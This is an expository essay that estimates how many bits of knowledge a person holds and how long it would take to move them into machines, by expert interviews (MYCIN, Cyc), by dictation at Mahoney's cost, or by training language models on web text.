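# Extracting human knowledge from brains: time estimates and the feasibility of whole-brain emulation as a route to AI

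## How much a person knows, and the ways it could be moved into a machine

Extracting human knowledge means getting what people know into a form that a computer can use. People already do this on a small scale when they explain a procedure to a programmer, and on a large scale when they publish text that an AI company later trains a model on. The most ambitious method, which nobody can yet carry out on a human, is to preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to see how its cells connect, and simulate it on a computer. How long any of this would take depends first on how much a person knows, and estimates of that can easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

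Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes down a fibre to other neurons. The signal crosses from one cell to the next at a junction called a synapse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks*, a 2025 review, and some 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. Experience changes synapses. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, it grows stronger and physically larger, and most neuroscientists think memories are physically stored in such changes.

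Researchers count knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) explains the unit with the game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can identify one item among 2^20, or about a million, so a guesser who wins routinely has shown that the other player was choosing among roughly a million things. A question yields less than one bit if the guesser can partly predict the answer, so the same sentence can carry many bits to a newcomer and almost none to an expert.

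Human knowledge could be moved into a machine in four ways. People could tell the machine what they know, it could learn from what people have already written, it could learn from recordings of people working and talking, or engineers could scan a brain and rebuild it in software. Telling and writing leave out most tacit knowledge, which is what people can do but cannot fully put into words, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Recordings capture tacit knowledge as far as it shows in behaviour. A scan could in principle capture all of it, if it recorded the right features of the tissue.

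Scanning also aims to produce an emulation rather than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation as matching a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, and a whole-brain emulation does this for an entire brain. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain is like. AI that engineers program and train without copying a particular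 brain is called de novo AI, and this includes today's language models, however much human writing they were trained on.

For any route, a first estimate of the time comes from one division:

time = knowledge not yet held ÷ (extraction rate × people working in parallel)

The extraction rate is the number of bits per second that the route can take from one person, and "not yet held" excludes what the machine has already learned elsewhere. Suppose someone knows a billion bits that a machine lacks and can pass on 10 of them each second. Passing them all on would take 100 million seconds, which is a little over three years without sleep, or nine and a half years of eight-hour days. Both figures, the billion and the 10, come from published research and need some explanation.

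### Landauer's billion bits

The estimate of a billion bits comes from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he measured memory by what people could show they had learned, without making assumptions about the brain's physical structure. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. He pooled his own and others' experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. In many of the experiments, people who had never seen or heard the material also took the test, and Landauer used the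 difference between the groups' scores to remove what an intelligent person could have guessed. Dividing the remaining information by the study time gave very nearly two bits per second for visual, verbal and musical material alike.

*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains the simple model Landauer used to convert scores on picture-memory tests into bits. The model gives each picture a random code b bits long, and mistakes happen when two pictures get the same code. Shorter codes collide more often, so the code length can be calculated from the error rate. Adults tested by Brady and colleagues picked the familiar picture over a new one 93% of the time, which works out to 13.8 bits per picture under this model.

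The same reasoning applies to an older experiment by Lionel Standing, described in the 2026 review *Visual memory*. Standing's subjects looked at 10,000 magazine pictures for several seconds each, and a week later they scored better than 90% on a recognition test. In the model, a new picture's b-bit code matches at least one of the 10,000 stored codes with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−b)^10,000. When it does, the viewer has to guess and is right half the time, so a score of 90% means that matches occur in 20% of trials. Solving for b gives about 15.5 bits. At five seconds a picture, that is about three bits per second, close to Landauer's two.

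Fifteen bits is far less than the millions in an image file, but it is what a person needs to tell a seen picture from an unseen one. The viewer may well remember details the test did not cover, so a recognition score gives only a lower bound on what they remember. Merkle thinks the final estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Two bits per second, for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years, comes to about 3 × 10^9 bits. Landauer's total, which allows for forgetting, is around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The two-bit rate already includes some forgetting, because the tests came after a delay, but it doesn't include the slower loss over years. In a simple model of that loss, a person learns at a constant rate and forgets a fixed fraction of what they know each year. If half of what they learn is gone after 17 years, a 70-year-old is left with about 10^9 bits. A half-life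 of 35 years leaves 1.6 × 10^9, and one of 7 years leaves 0.4 × 10^9, so the total varies less with the half-life than one might expect. Real forgetting is less uniform than this. *Visual memory* also recounts a study by Bahrick and colleagues, whose subjects recognised almost all their classmates' yearbook photographs 50 years after leaving school.

The larger worry is that Landauer's estimate of a billion bits covers only knowledge that shows up on tests of recall and recognition. As Merkle points out, Landauer did not measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle. He also did not measure most of the manual skill of a surgeon or a joiner. Such tacit knowledge would add to the total, but nobody has a comparable figure for it.

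### Counting synapses instead

Older estimates were based on the brain's physical workings and were far higher. Merkle lists John von Neumann's figure of 10^20 bits, which counts every neural impulse in a lifetime and so measures signals transmitted more than information stored. Another approach counts the synapses, estimated at 10^13 to 10^15, and assumes each can hold a few bits.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure how many bits a synapse can store. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block was about six thousandths of a millimetre on a side and contained 449 synapses. In a few places, one incoming fibre made two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Two such synapses have the same history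 of signals, so if experience sets synaptic strength, they should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely that strength is set.

The synapses in each pair turned out to be nearly identical in size, which is a good stand-in for strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8%, while the largest synapses in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With that much scatter, the range holds about 26 sizes that an observer could tell from their neighbours 69% of the time, which is 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26). Requiring 76% accuracy gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Earlier estimates were one or two bits, according to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*.

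The evidence for 5 bits per synapse is thin, since it comes from only 17 pairs of synapses, all from one part of the brain, in three rats. Zheng and Meister multiply 5 bits by 10^14 synapses to get 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes, which is half a million times Landauer's figure. The thin evidence hardly matters here, because the older value of one bit per synapse would still give a total 100,000 times Landauer's figure.

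The two numbers do not conflict, because they measure different things. The synapse count gives storage capacity: the number of bits needed to specify every synapse if each could take any strength independently of the rest. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate even as an upper bound, since most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* adds that an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read both its strength and its location, which also carries information, whereas the brain can reach its memories only through the spikes its neurons produce. How much a network can store and safely retrieve through spikes is therefore a separate question from how much its parts could hold. Landauer seems to have wanted to stress the difference in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People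 Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

A scan has to record the whole connectome, the map of which neuron connects to which. Nobody can look at a synapse and tell which memory it serves, if any, so a scan cannot pick out only the useful billion bits. *the brain and the web*, an essay on Alan Dix's website, calculates the size of such a record. Each neuron has a serial number, and the entry for each synapse gives the serial number of the neuron at the other end and the strength of the connection. With 10 billion neurons, the serial number takes 34 bits, and Dix allows 6 for the strength, making 40 bits per synapse. With 86 billion neurons, the serial number takes 37 bits. At 42 or 43 bits each, 10^14 synapses need about 4 × 10^15 bits, or 500 terabytes. The microscope images used to make the map take up far more space.

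Most of this record consists of addresses. At 4 × 10^15 bits, it is about four million times larger than Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and it would have to be that large even for someone who had learned very little. Dictating it at 10 bits per second would take about 13 million years, so no one could specify a brain synapse by synapse in a diary.

A minority of biologists doubt that long-term memory is stored in the synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, collects evidence that is hard to reconcile with synaptic storage. Most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced within two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that the machinery that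 reads genes also stores memories, and acknowledges that this is speculative. If something like this were true, Landauer's figure would stand, since he measured people and made no assumption about where memories are stored. But a scan that mapped only synapses would miss part of what it was meant to capture.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, approach the question through behaviour. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only the differences that matter to the task, and express the result in bits per second. In their simplest example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second.

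Fingers are not the limit, apparently. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder spent some 5.5 seconds looking, so the pure looking went at about 12 bits per second. Memory champions have taken in the order of a shuffled deck, 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, which is 18 bits per second, and they had to hold it for five minutes before recall. The rest of Zheng and Meister's survey looks like this:

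| Activity | Time span | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice-reaction experiments | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris, high-ranked players | minutes | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional player | minutes | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks, best performance | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
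| Speech in 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30–50 |

The listed rates span a factor of ten, so "about 10" is a loose summary. Some of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much context a listener uses, as the two entries for spoken language show. The figure of 13 bits per second is 160 words a minute at one bit per character, which assumes a listener who uses all the surrounding context to predict what comes next. If the listener uses less context, the same words count for more bits. Modern language models are very good at using context, so the lower figure is safer for estimating how fast a person could tell a machine things.

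Zheng and Meister also estimate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They add at most 6 × 10^9 bits for the genome, the brain's other source of information, and the sum fits on a thumb drive. Their lifetime figure is 30 times Landauer's estimate, but most of the difference comes from deliberate exaggeration, since they wanted an upper bound. Using the 2 bits per second that Landauer found people retain reduces the figure to 6 × 10^9. Allowing for eight hours' sleep a night reduces it to 4 × 10^9, and shortening the life to 70 years reduces it to 3 × 10^9. Forgetting accounts for the rest. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is a fair reason to trust the order of magnitude for the kind of knowledge both can measure.

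The obvious objections mostly do not change the estimate much. People said to have photographic memory do not dominate the memory championships. A 1970 report described a subject who could mentally fuse two random-dot images seen on different days, which would require about 100 bits per second, but no supporting study has appeared since. Another objection is that the brain also learns without awareness. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex rewired itself to match, but a change from seeing lines at all angles to seeing them only within a 40-degree range amounts to log2(180/40), or about two bits. However, one example from early vision cannot show that all unconscious learning involves so little information.

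In a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski challenge the figure on this point. Britton Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that the survey left out the unconscious control a body needs to stand and walk, and that including it would raise the rate enormously. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains why both positions can hold. The 10 bits include only information that changes the outcome of the task. Which key a typist hits counts, but hitting the same key slightly harder does not, because the text is unchanged.

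This way of counting is right for dictation, but it ignores how hard a pianist's finger comes down, which is much of the skill. Tacit knowledge lies largely in the variation that the method discards as noise, and Landauer's tests missed it too. The figures of 10^9 bits and 10 bits per second are therefore best read as estimates for knowledge people can put into words, and are of little use for measuring skills they can perform but not describe.

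### What other people know already

People know many of the same things, so the total for humanity is less than the total for one person multiplied by the population. Language is the clearest case, because a machine that has learned English from one speaker has little left to learn about it from the next. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly word meanings and very little grammar. That is just over 1% of Landauer's billion bits.

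If S is the knowledge that everyone shares and U is what each person alone knows, then N people together know S + N × U. If 8 billion people each knew a billion bits and had nothing in common, the total would be 8 × 10^18 bits, about an exabyte. If 99% of what each person knew were common to all, the shared part would count once and the private 1% would count 8 billion times, for a total of 8 × 10^16 bits, or 10 petabytes. At 99.9%, the total would be one petabyte. The shared part is a negligible fraction of the total unless people have practically everything in common.

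Real knowledge falls between these extremes, shared by a family, a trade or a town. If a typical bit is known to m people, humanity's total is about 8 × 10^18 ÷ m bits. The value of m is over a billion for the meaning of a common English word and two for what a couple said to each other at breakfast. No one seems to have measured a sensible average, so any estimate of the cost of collecting human knowledge includes a guess at it. This includes the $1 quadrillion estimate from 2013 that Mahoney recalls in *The Future of AI* (2025), which was mostly for collecting a billion bits per person at the speed of speech or typing.

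People can also convey the knowledge they share faster by dividing the work. At 10 bits per second, one person would need about 350 hours to convey 12.5 million bits of English, while a thousand speakers who split the job without overlap would finish in 21 minutes. Recruiting more people does not speed up the transfer of private knowledge, because nobody else has it. If 1% of a person's billion bits belongs to that person alone, conveying it takes 10^6 seconds, or about 280 hours of talking.

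## Telling a machine what people know

A person could convey their private knowledge in 280 hours of talk only to a machine that can follow ordinary speech. No such machine existed for most of the history of AI, so anyone who wanted to give a computer an expert's knowledge had to translate it into a formal language, usually one rule at a time.

In the 1970s and 1980s people used this approach to build expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules that came from a specialist. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections and choosing treatments. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, explains that specialists rarely wrote the rules alone. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, worked out what rules the answers implied, and typed them in.

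Typing in a rule was easy. In an example from 1974, the engineer enters a rule, in near-English, that an organism is probably a Bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that doesn't hold a certain stain), lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably got in through the gut. When prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the engineer enters 9. The program then prints a reworded version of the rule for the engineer to approve, with "gram-negative rod" split into separate conditions for stain and shape.

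Finding out what the rules should be took far longer. The hardest part came first, when the engineer had to help the specialist name the relevant concepts and say how they were related. The engineer knew little about the field, and the words a doctor uses to explain medicine to a beginner are probably too crude for expert diagnosis. Once the two had a common vocabulary, they added the rules quickly, but testing was slow. The specialist proposed a change, the engineer made it, and the program reran old cases. If the change had spoiled any of them, the two discussed it and tried again. Otherwise the specialist tried new cases until one came out wrong and required another change. They stopped when the program had handled a substantial number of new cases correctly.

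The team thought the slowness of this cycle was one of the key problems in building an expert system, and wrote several programs to speed it up. The most ambitious, TEIRESIAS, helped a specialist track down a faulty rule while working through a case. The team considered the experiment a success, but the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. The builders of another program, which interprets breathing tests, chose 100 cases to cover the range of lung diseases and got 55 rules from them. Their expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules written so far.

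AI researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, cites it as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. Most businesses chose relational databases instead. These store facts in tables and cannot reason from them, but they are far easier to build and maintain.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on anything their builders had not foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about a project called Cyc, attributes this mainly to a lack of common sense. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a rusty car with reddish spots, might diagnose measles because nobody had entered a rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

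### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that one very large project could solve both problems. A program with common sense could fall back on it when its specialised rules failed. New knowledge would also be easier to add, because it would usually resemble something already there. In 1983 Lenat and several other prominent AI researchers met at Stanford and roughly estimated that the work would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. Late in 1984 he left the university to start Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.

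The first published plan was more modest. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia and everything a reader must already know to understand it. They planned to do this by hand because the AI of the time could extract almost nothing from raw text.

The paper works through the first article the team tried, a short entry on coke. The entry describes coke as a hard, gray, porous fuel with a lot of carbon in it, left over when bituminous coal is heated without air, and used in blast furnaces to extract metals from ores. The team first put these facts into a frame, a form with a slot for each property. Even this was not simple, because coke is hard compared with coal but not compared with diamond, so the team had to make the slot for hardness relative to other solid fuels.

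Next they moved each fact up to the most general concept it was true of. Their frame for irrigation started with a long account of how irrigation works, but nearly all of it applied to transporting anything. Once they had moved those facts to the concept of transport, the frames for evaporation, clouds and rain took little time to write.

The team then turned to the facts that the encyclopedia's writer had left unstated. Half a lump of coke is still coke. Fuel usually gets used up. Nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke was worth more than the coal. Each of these facts rests on others, and the team noticed that tracing them could in principle go on for ever. In practice it soon led to basic facts about physics, money and what people want.

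Longer articles also left facts unstated between their sentences. A reader who learns that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened will assume that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain why he would have heard, the team had to enter the fact that news of famous people travels, then reasons why people pass news on, which led them to draw up a tree of human goals. Finally, they wrote questions that anyone who had read the article should be able to answer, and added whatever Cyc needed to answer them.

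Lenat and colleagues did not expect to go through all this 30,000 times. They thought an encyclopedia had only about 400 distinct kinds of article. After encoding one of each, they would hire 10 to 50 lightly trained people to do the remaining 99% by copying and editing. To enter Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the frame for pewter and change whatever was different. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team allowed a day for each paragraph:

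30,000 paragraphs × 1 day ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

This phase was planned to take about five years, from 1988 to 1993, which works out to 30 people, or 150 person-years. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* has nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so covering it at the same speed would take 6,750 person-years.

The estimate of 150 person-years depended on how fast the need for new common sense fell. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense frames. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles, the average would fall to 0.1. If it stayed in the dozens, nobody could encode a paragraph a day by copying and editing, and the estimate would be far too low. Lenat and colleagues wrote in advance that if encoding one article of each kind was not within reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire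 project.

By about 1990 the Cyc team had decided that the knowledge missing from the encyclopedia mattered more than its contents, and had begun to rebuild Cyc in a more expressive logical language. Lenat's 1995 progress report, also titled *CYC*, gives a total of 100 person-years of work since 1984, which had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handmade axioms. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 12 minutes an axiom. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, gives totals of 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, which come to about 8 minutes and $7 a rule. Many of these must be simple facts, because Lenat estimated that a real rule took about 80 minutes, including the interviewing and debugging.

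Cyc took 13 times as much work as the 1985 plan allowed for the encyclopedia, though 2,000 person-years is exactly in the middle of the range from the 1983 meeting. The rough calculation was a very good forecast of effort, but Lenat misjudged how much that effort would achieve.

He expected Cyc to eventually contain enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. In 1990 he thought this would happen by 1995, and in 1995 he thought it would happen within ten years. In 2001 he hoped internet volunteers would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions, which he thought was about what a typical person knows, by 2007. It never got near that number and never began to learn on its own in the way he had described.

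MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives examples of facts that Cyc contained, including that Isaac Newton is dead, that apples fall when dropped and are smaller than people, and that nobody can throw an apple into space. Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc", meaning that most of what was missing belonged to specialized fields such as finance or oncology. A company called Lucid was turning Cyc into products, including a personal assistant, and was working with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies.

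Cyc failed as a test of whether hand-entered knowledge would grow into general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls it neither a success nor a failure, and points out that very few AI companies have stayed in business for 40 years. The company's survival shows that customers found Cyc worth paying for. It is not much evidence that the common-sense knowledge was worth what it cost, because the commercial uses known outside the company look much like ordinary expert systems and database work.

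Cyc's 30 million assertions come to about 1.5 billion bits if each one simply links three concepts. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so three take about 50. This estimate is probably too high, since the concepts in a sensible statement partly predict each other, though complicated rules would take more bits. The total is close to Landauer's billion bits for what a person remembers. By that measure Cyc had about as much knowledge as an adult, but it could do very little of what an adult can do. A billion bits are evidently not enough unless they encode the right knowledge and the program can use it.

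Fifty bits in 8 minutes is an extraction rate of about 0.1 bits per second, or a hundredth of the speed at which people type or talk. Most of the time went on working out what to say in the formal language.

### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, assumed that a machine would understand people directly, so no knowledge engineer would be needed and the only time required would be the time people spend talking. His 2013 essay, *The Cost of AI*, put the cost of automating all human labour at $1 quadrillion. Clark summarised it in the newsletter *Import AI* in 2017. The finished system would need 10^26 operations per second and 10^25 bits of memory, and it would take in knowledge from each person at 7 bits per second. The memory comes to roughly 10^15 bits for each person on Earth, which looks like an allowance for the brain's synapses. That is a million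 times the billion bits of knowledge Mahoney wanted to collect from each person, but collecting those billion bits made up most of the cost.

In *The future of AGI*, a 2019 mailing-list post, Mahoney explains why. An AI needs hardware, software and knowledge, and only the hardware gets cheaper with Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors. People speak at about 150 words a minute however fast computers are. The knowledge should even get more expensive. Mahoney says the world's total pay is growing by 3–4% a year, and if the price of an hour of someone's time grew that fast, it would double in about 20 years.

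Seven bits per second is a reasonable rate for this purpose. At one bit per character, it is what someone produces by typing 84 words a minute. At 150 spoken words a minute, it allows a little under 3 bits a word, which is low but possible if the listener is very good at guessing what comes next. The time for one person is then

10^9 bits ÷ 7 bits per second = 143 million seconds ≈ 40,000 hours

or 20 working years of 2,000 hours. Other rates give quite different answers:

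| How the knowledge gets in | Bits per second | Hours for 10^9 bits | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand entry, at Cyc's average | 0.1 | 2.8 million | 1,400 |
| Mahoney's rate | 7 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Typing 120 words a minute | 10 | 28,000 | 14 |
| Speaking 160 words a minute, full use of context | 13 | 21,000 | 11 |
| Speaking, limited use of context | 39 | 7,100 | 3.6 |

The last rate comes from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues, who measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it. A machine that has followed the conversation can predict syllables far better, so each one gives it much less new information than the rate implies. The 3.6 years are therefore a lower limit, and roughly 10 to 20 years is more realistic for a person who talks all day.

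It would also take twenty years to record what all of humanity knows, if everyone talked at once, each to a separate machine. But people keep learning while they talk. Someone who accumulates a billion bits over 70 years gains about 14 million a year, while 2,000 hours of talking a year conveys about 50 million. At those rates, catching up would take nearly 28 years. It might take less, because people who spend every working day dictating might learn more slowly.

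For 7 billion people, 40,000 hours each makes 2.8 × 10^14 hours. If collecting knowledge used up the entire quadrillion dollars, the pay would be

$10^15 ÷ (2.8 × 10^14 hours) ≈ $3.60 an hour

or about $143,000 per person. That is half the US federal minimum wage, but most people do not live in the United States, and many of the 7 billion are children.

Global wages provide another check on the total. Mahoney says that the world pays people $87 trillion a year for work that machines cannot do. If everyone with a job instead talked to a machine for 20 years at the same pay, the bill would be $1.7 quadrillion. But $87 trillion is roughly the whole output of the world economy, and wages are only about half of that, so the bill would be about $0.9 quadrillion. The estimate is therefore about right on its own assumptions. It would also be a reasonable investment, because a machine that replaced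 $87 trillion of work a year would pay back a quadrillion dollars in less than 12 years.

The assumption that matters most is how much of each person's knowledge the machine has to get from that particular person. If other people can supply the rest, the hours fall in proportion:

| Knowledge only that person can supply | Hours of talking per person | Total cost at $3.60 an hour | Hourly pay that would still cost $1 quadrillion |
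|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | $1 quadrillion | $3.60 |
| 10% | 4,000 | $100 trillion | $36 |
| 1% | 400 | $10 trillion | $360 |
| 0.1% | 40 | $1 trillion | $3,600 |

The table leaves out shared knowledge, which costs almost nothing if everyone shares it. When smaller groups share knowledge, the total cost is a quadrillion dollars divided by the number of people who know a typical piece. That comes to $10 trillion, or about six weeks of world output, if 100 people know each piece, and $1 trillion, or about four days, if 1,000 do.

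These savings depend on the machine asking only about what it lacks. Nobody can say which 1% of their knowledge is theirs alone, and someone who talks about everything they know will need the full 40,000 hours, most of them spent on knowledge the machine already has. In the 1970s, TEIRESIAS addressed a small version of this problem by summarizing MYCIN's existing rules and using the summaries to suggest where a new rule looked incomplete. A machine interviewing all of humanity would need to do this for every subject at once.

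### Where the estimate could go wrong

Dividing a billion bits by a rate treats knowledge as separate items that a person can hand over in any order. The MYCIN team similarly assumed that their rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others, but found that this was only partly true. Experts had trouble deciding how certain a conclusion was until they had compared it with similar rules, and they sometimes had to know how the program would combine the rules before they could write a good one. Cyc had the same problem. At one stage it concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everyone it had been told about was.

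Connections between pieces of knowledge can also save time, as with pewter and Britannia metal. Judging by Cyc's records, the saving was modest. An assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015, but by then much of the work was for business customers, and encoding a company's written rules is easier than working out what everyone knows about apples. Even if the whole improvement came from having more knowledge to build on, a factor of seven over three decades is much slower than the progress expected of a machine that could accelerate its own learning.

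A more serious problem is that people can't state much of what they know. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods for interviewing experts, warns that the builders of these systems often trust textbooks and experts' accounts of how they solve problems too much. An expert may sincerely describe a method that they don't use. People also leave out common sense because it seems too obvious to mention. For example, someone explaining coke, the fuel, to a friend wouldn't think to add that half a lump of it is still coke.

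Even a plain statement can leave a lot out. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in an encyclopedia's remark that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be small in absolute terms, compared with other water birds' wings, or relative to the grebe's body. The writer meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do. A listener who already knows about birds will probably understand this, but anyone else will need to ask several more questions.

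A billion bits is probably too low an estimate for manual work, because Landauer's tests did not measure physical skill. Lenat's plan also left out perceptual knowledge. Cyc could contain the fact that nobody can throw an apple into space but nothing about how to throw one. Mahoney's estimate is for automating all labour, including the work of plumbers and surgeons, so their physical skills would have to be collected some other way. He predicts on his 2025 page that surveillance of everyone on the planet will make armies obsolete, but he does not present it as a way to gather knowledge.

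On the same page, Mahoney suggests that his point may now be obvious, since three years of AI had not yet noticeably affected the job market. This is weak support, because companies can be slow to use a machine that already has the knowledge it needs, and such a machine can still lack a body or permission to act.

The assumption that people must be asked for their knowledge is the easiest to attack. When Mahoney made his argument in 2019, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a machine able to read the web would not need people to type in what they know. To the extent that he is right, the cost falls from a quadrillion dollars to that of collecting what nobody has written down.

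## Learning from what people have already written

Goertzel replied that Mahoney's speed limit, the rate at which people talk, "obviously makes no sense". He pointed out that face-recognition software had learned from huge numbers of photographs at once, without anyone describing a face to it. He expected computers to learn from the web in the same way once they could handle language well enough. No program could do this at the time, so his claim was a forecast too. Within a few years, developers proved him largely right by training language models to predict the next word of a text.

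### What a model learns by predicting words

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token the writer used. The model's error on a token, called the loss, is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

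Suppose a text mentions that people make coke by heating coal without air. A model that has learned only English grammar might give "air" a chance of 1 in 1,000 after "without", for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that has also learned some chemistry might give it 1 in 2, for a loss of one bit. The loss falls by about nine bits because the second model has learned how people make coke, which it can do from text without anyone interviewing a chemist. A model can also learn facts that writers leave out. Few people would write that half a lump of coke is still coke, but people do write about breaking up lumps and burning the pieces, and a model predicts such passages better if it has learned the unstated fact.

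The average loss on a large body of text has two parts:

loss = entropy of the writing + divergence of the model from the writers

Entropy is the surprise left for a reader who knows exactly how likely the writer is to choose each word. Divergence is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities, and it is the only part that training can reduce. A lower loss on text outside its training data therefore means the model has captured more of whatever led people to write as they did, including what they knew.

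Nobody can calculate the entropy of English exactly, but *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) collects several estimates. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and got 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The best compression programs reduce Wikipedia to a little under 0.9 bits per character, and extrapolating from language models gives 0.54. The value used for the typing and talking speeds above, one bit per character, is somewhat high but reasonable.

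The loss counts every bit equally, whether it concerns a drug dose or a comma. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models token by token. The better model's largest gains were often on punctuation marks or common words such as "of", which were hard to predict because they came just after a rare name or garbled web text. A lower loss is good evidence that a model has learned more, but a poor guide to how useful the new knowledge is.

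This method is fast. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is about 1.3 × 10^14 bits. If the training took three months, the text went in at about 16 million bits per second, as fast as 1.6 million people dictating day and night at 10 bits per second each. Much of the text is repetitive, so the rate for new knowledge would be lower.

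### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. In the revised version, the group estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives about 440 trillion tokens, but the median estimate is 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number.

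| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines can't reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | about 1,000 | |
| Messaging apps | about 1,000 | |

Developers discard most web text as junk or duplicates, and Villalobos and colleagues think 10% to 40% is worth keeping. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the group counts as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Keeping a fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, the group's central estimate, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

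The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to 330 trillion, so the median estimate for when the stock of text would run out was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is strictly efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. If they did this heavily, the text could run out as early as 2025.

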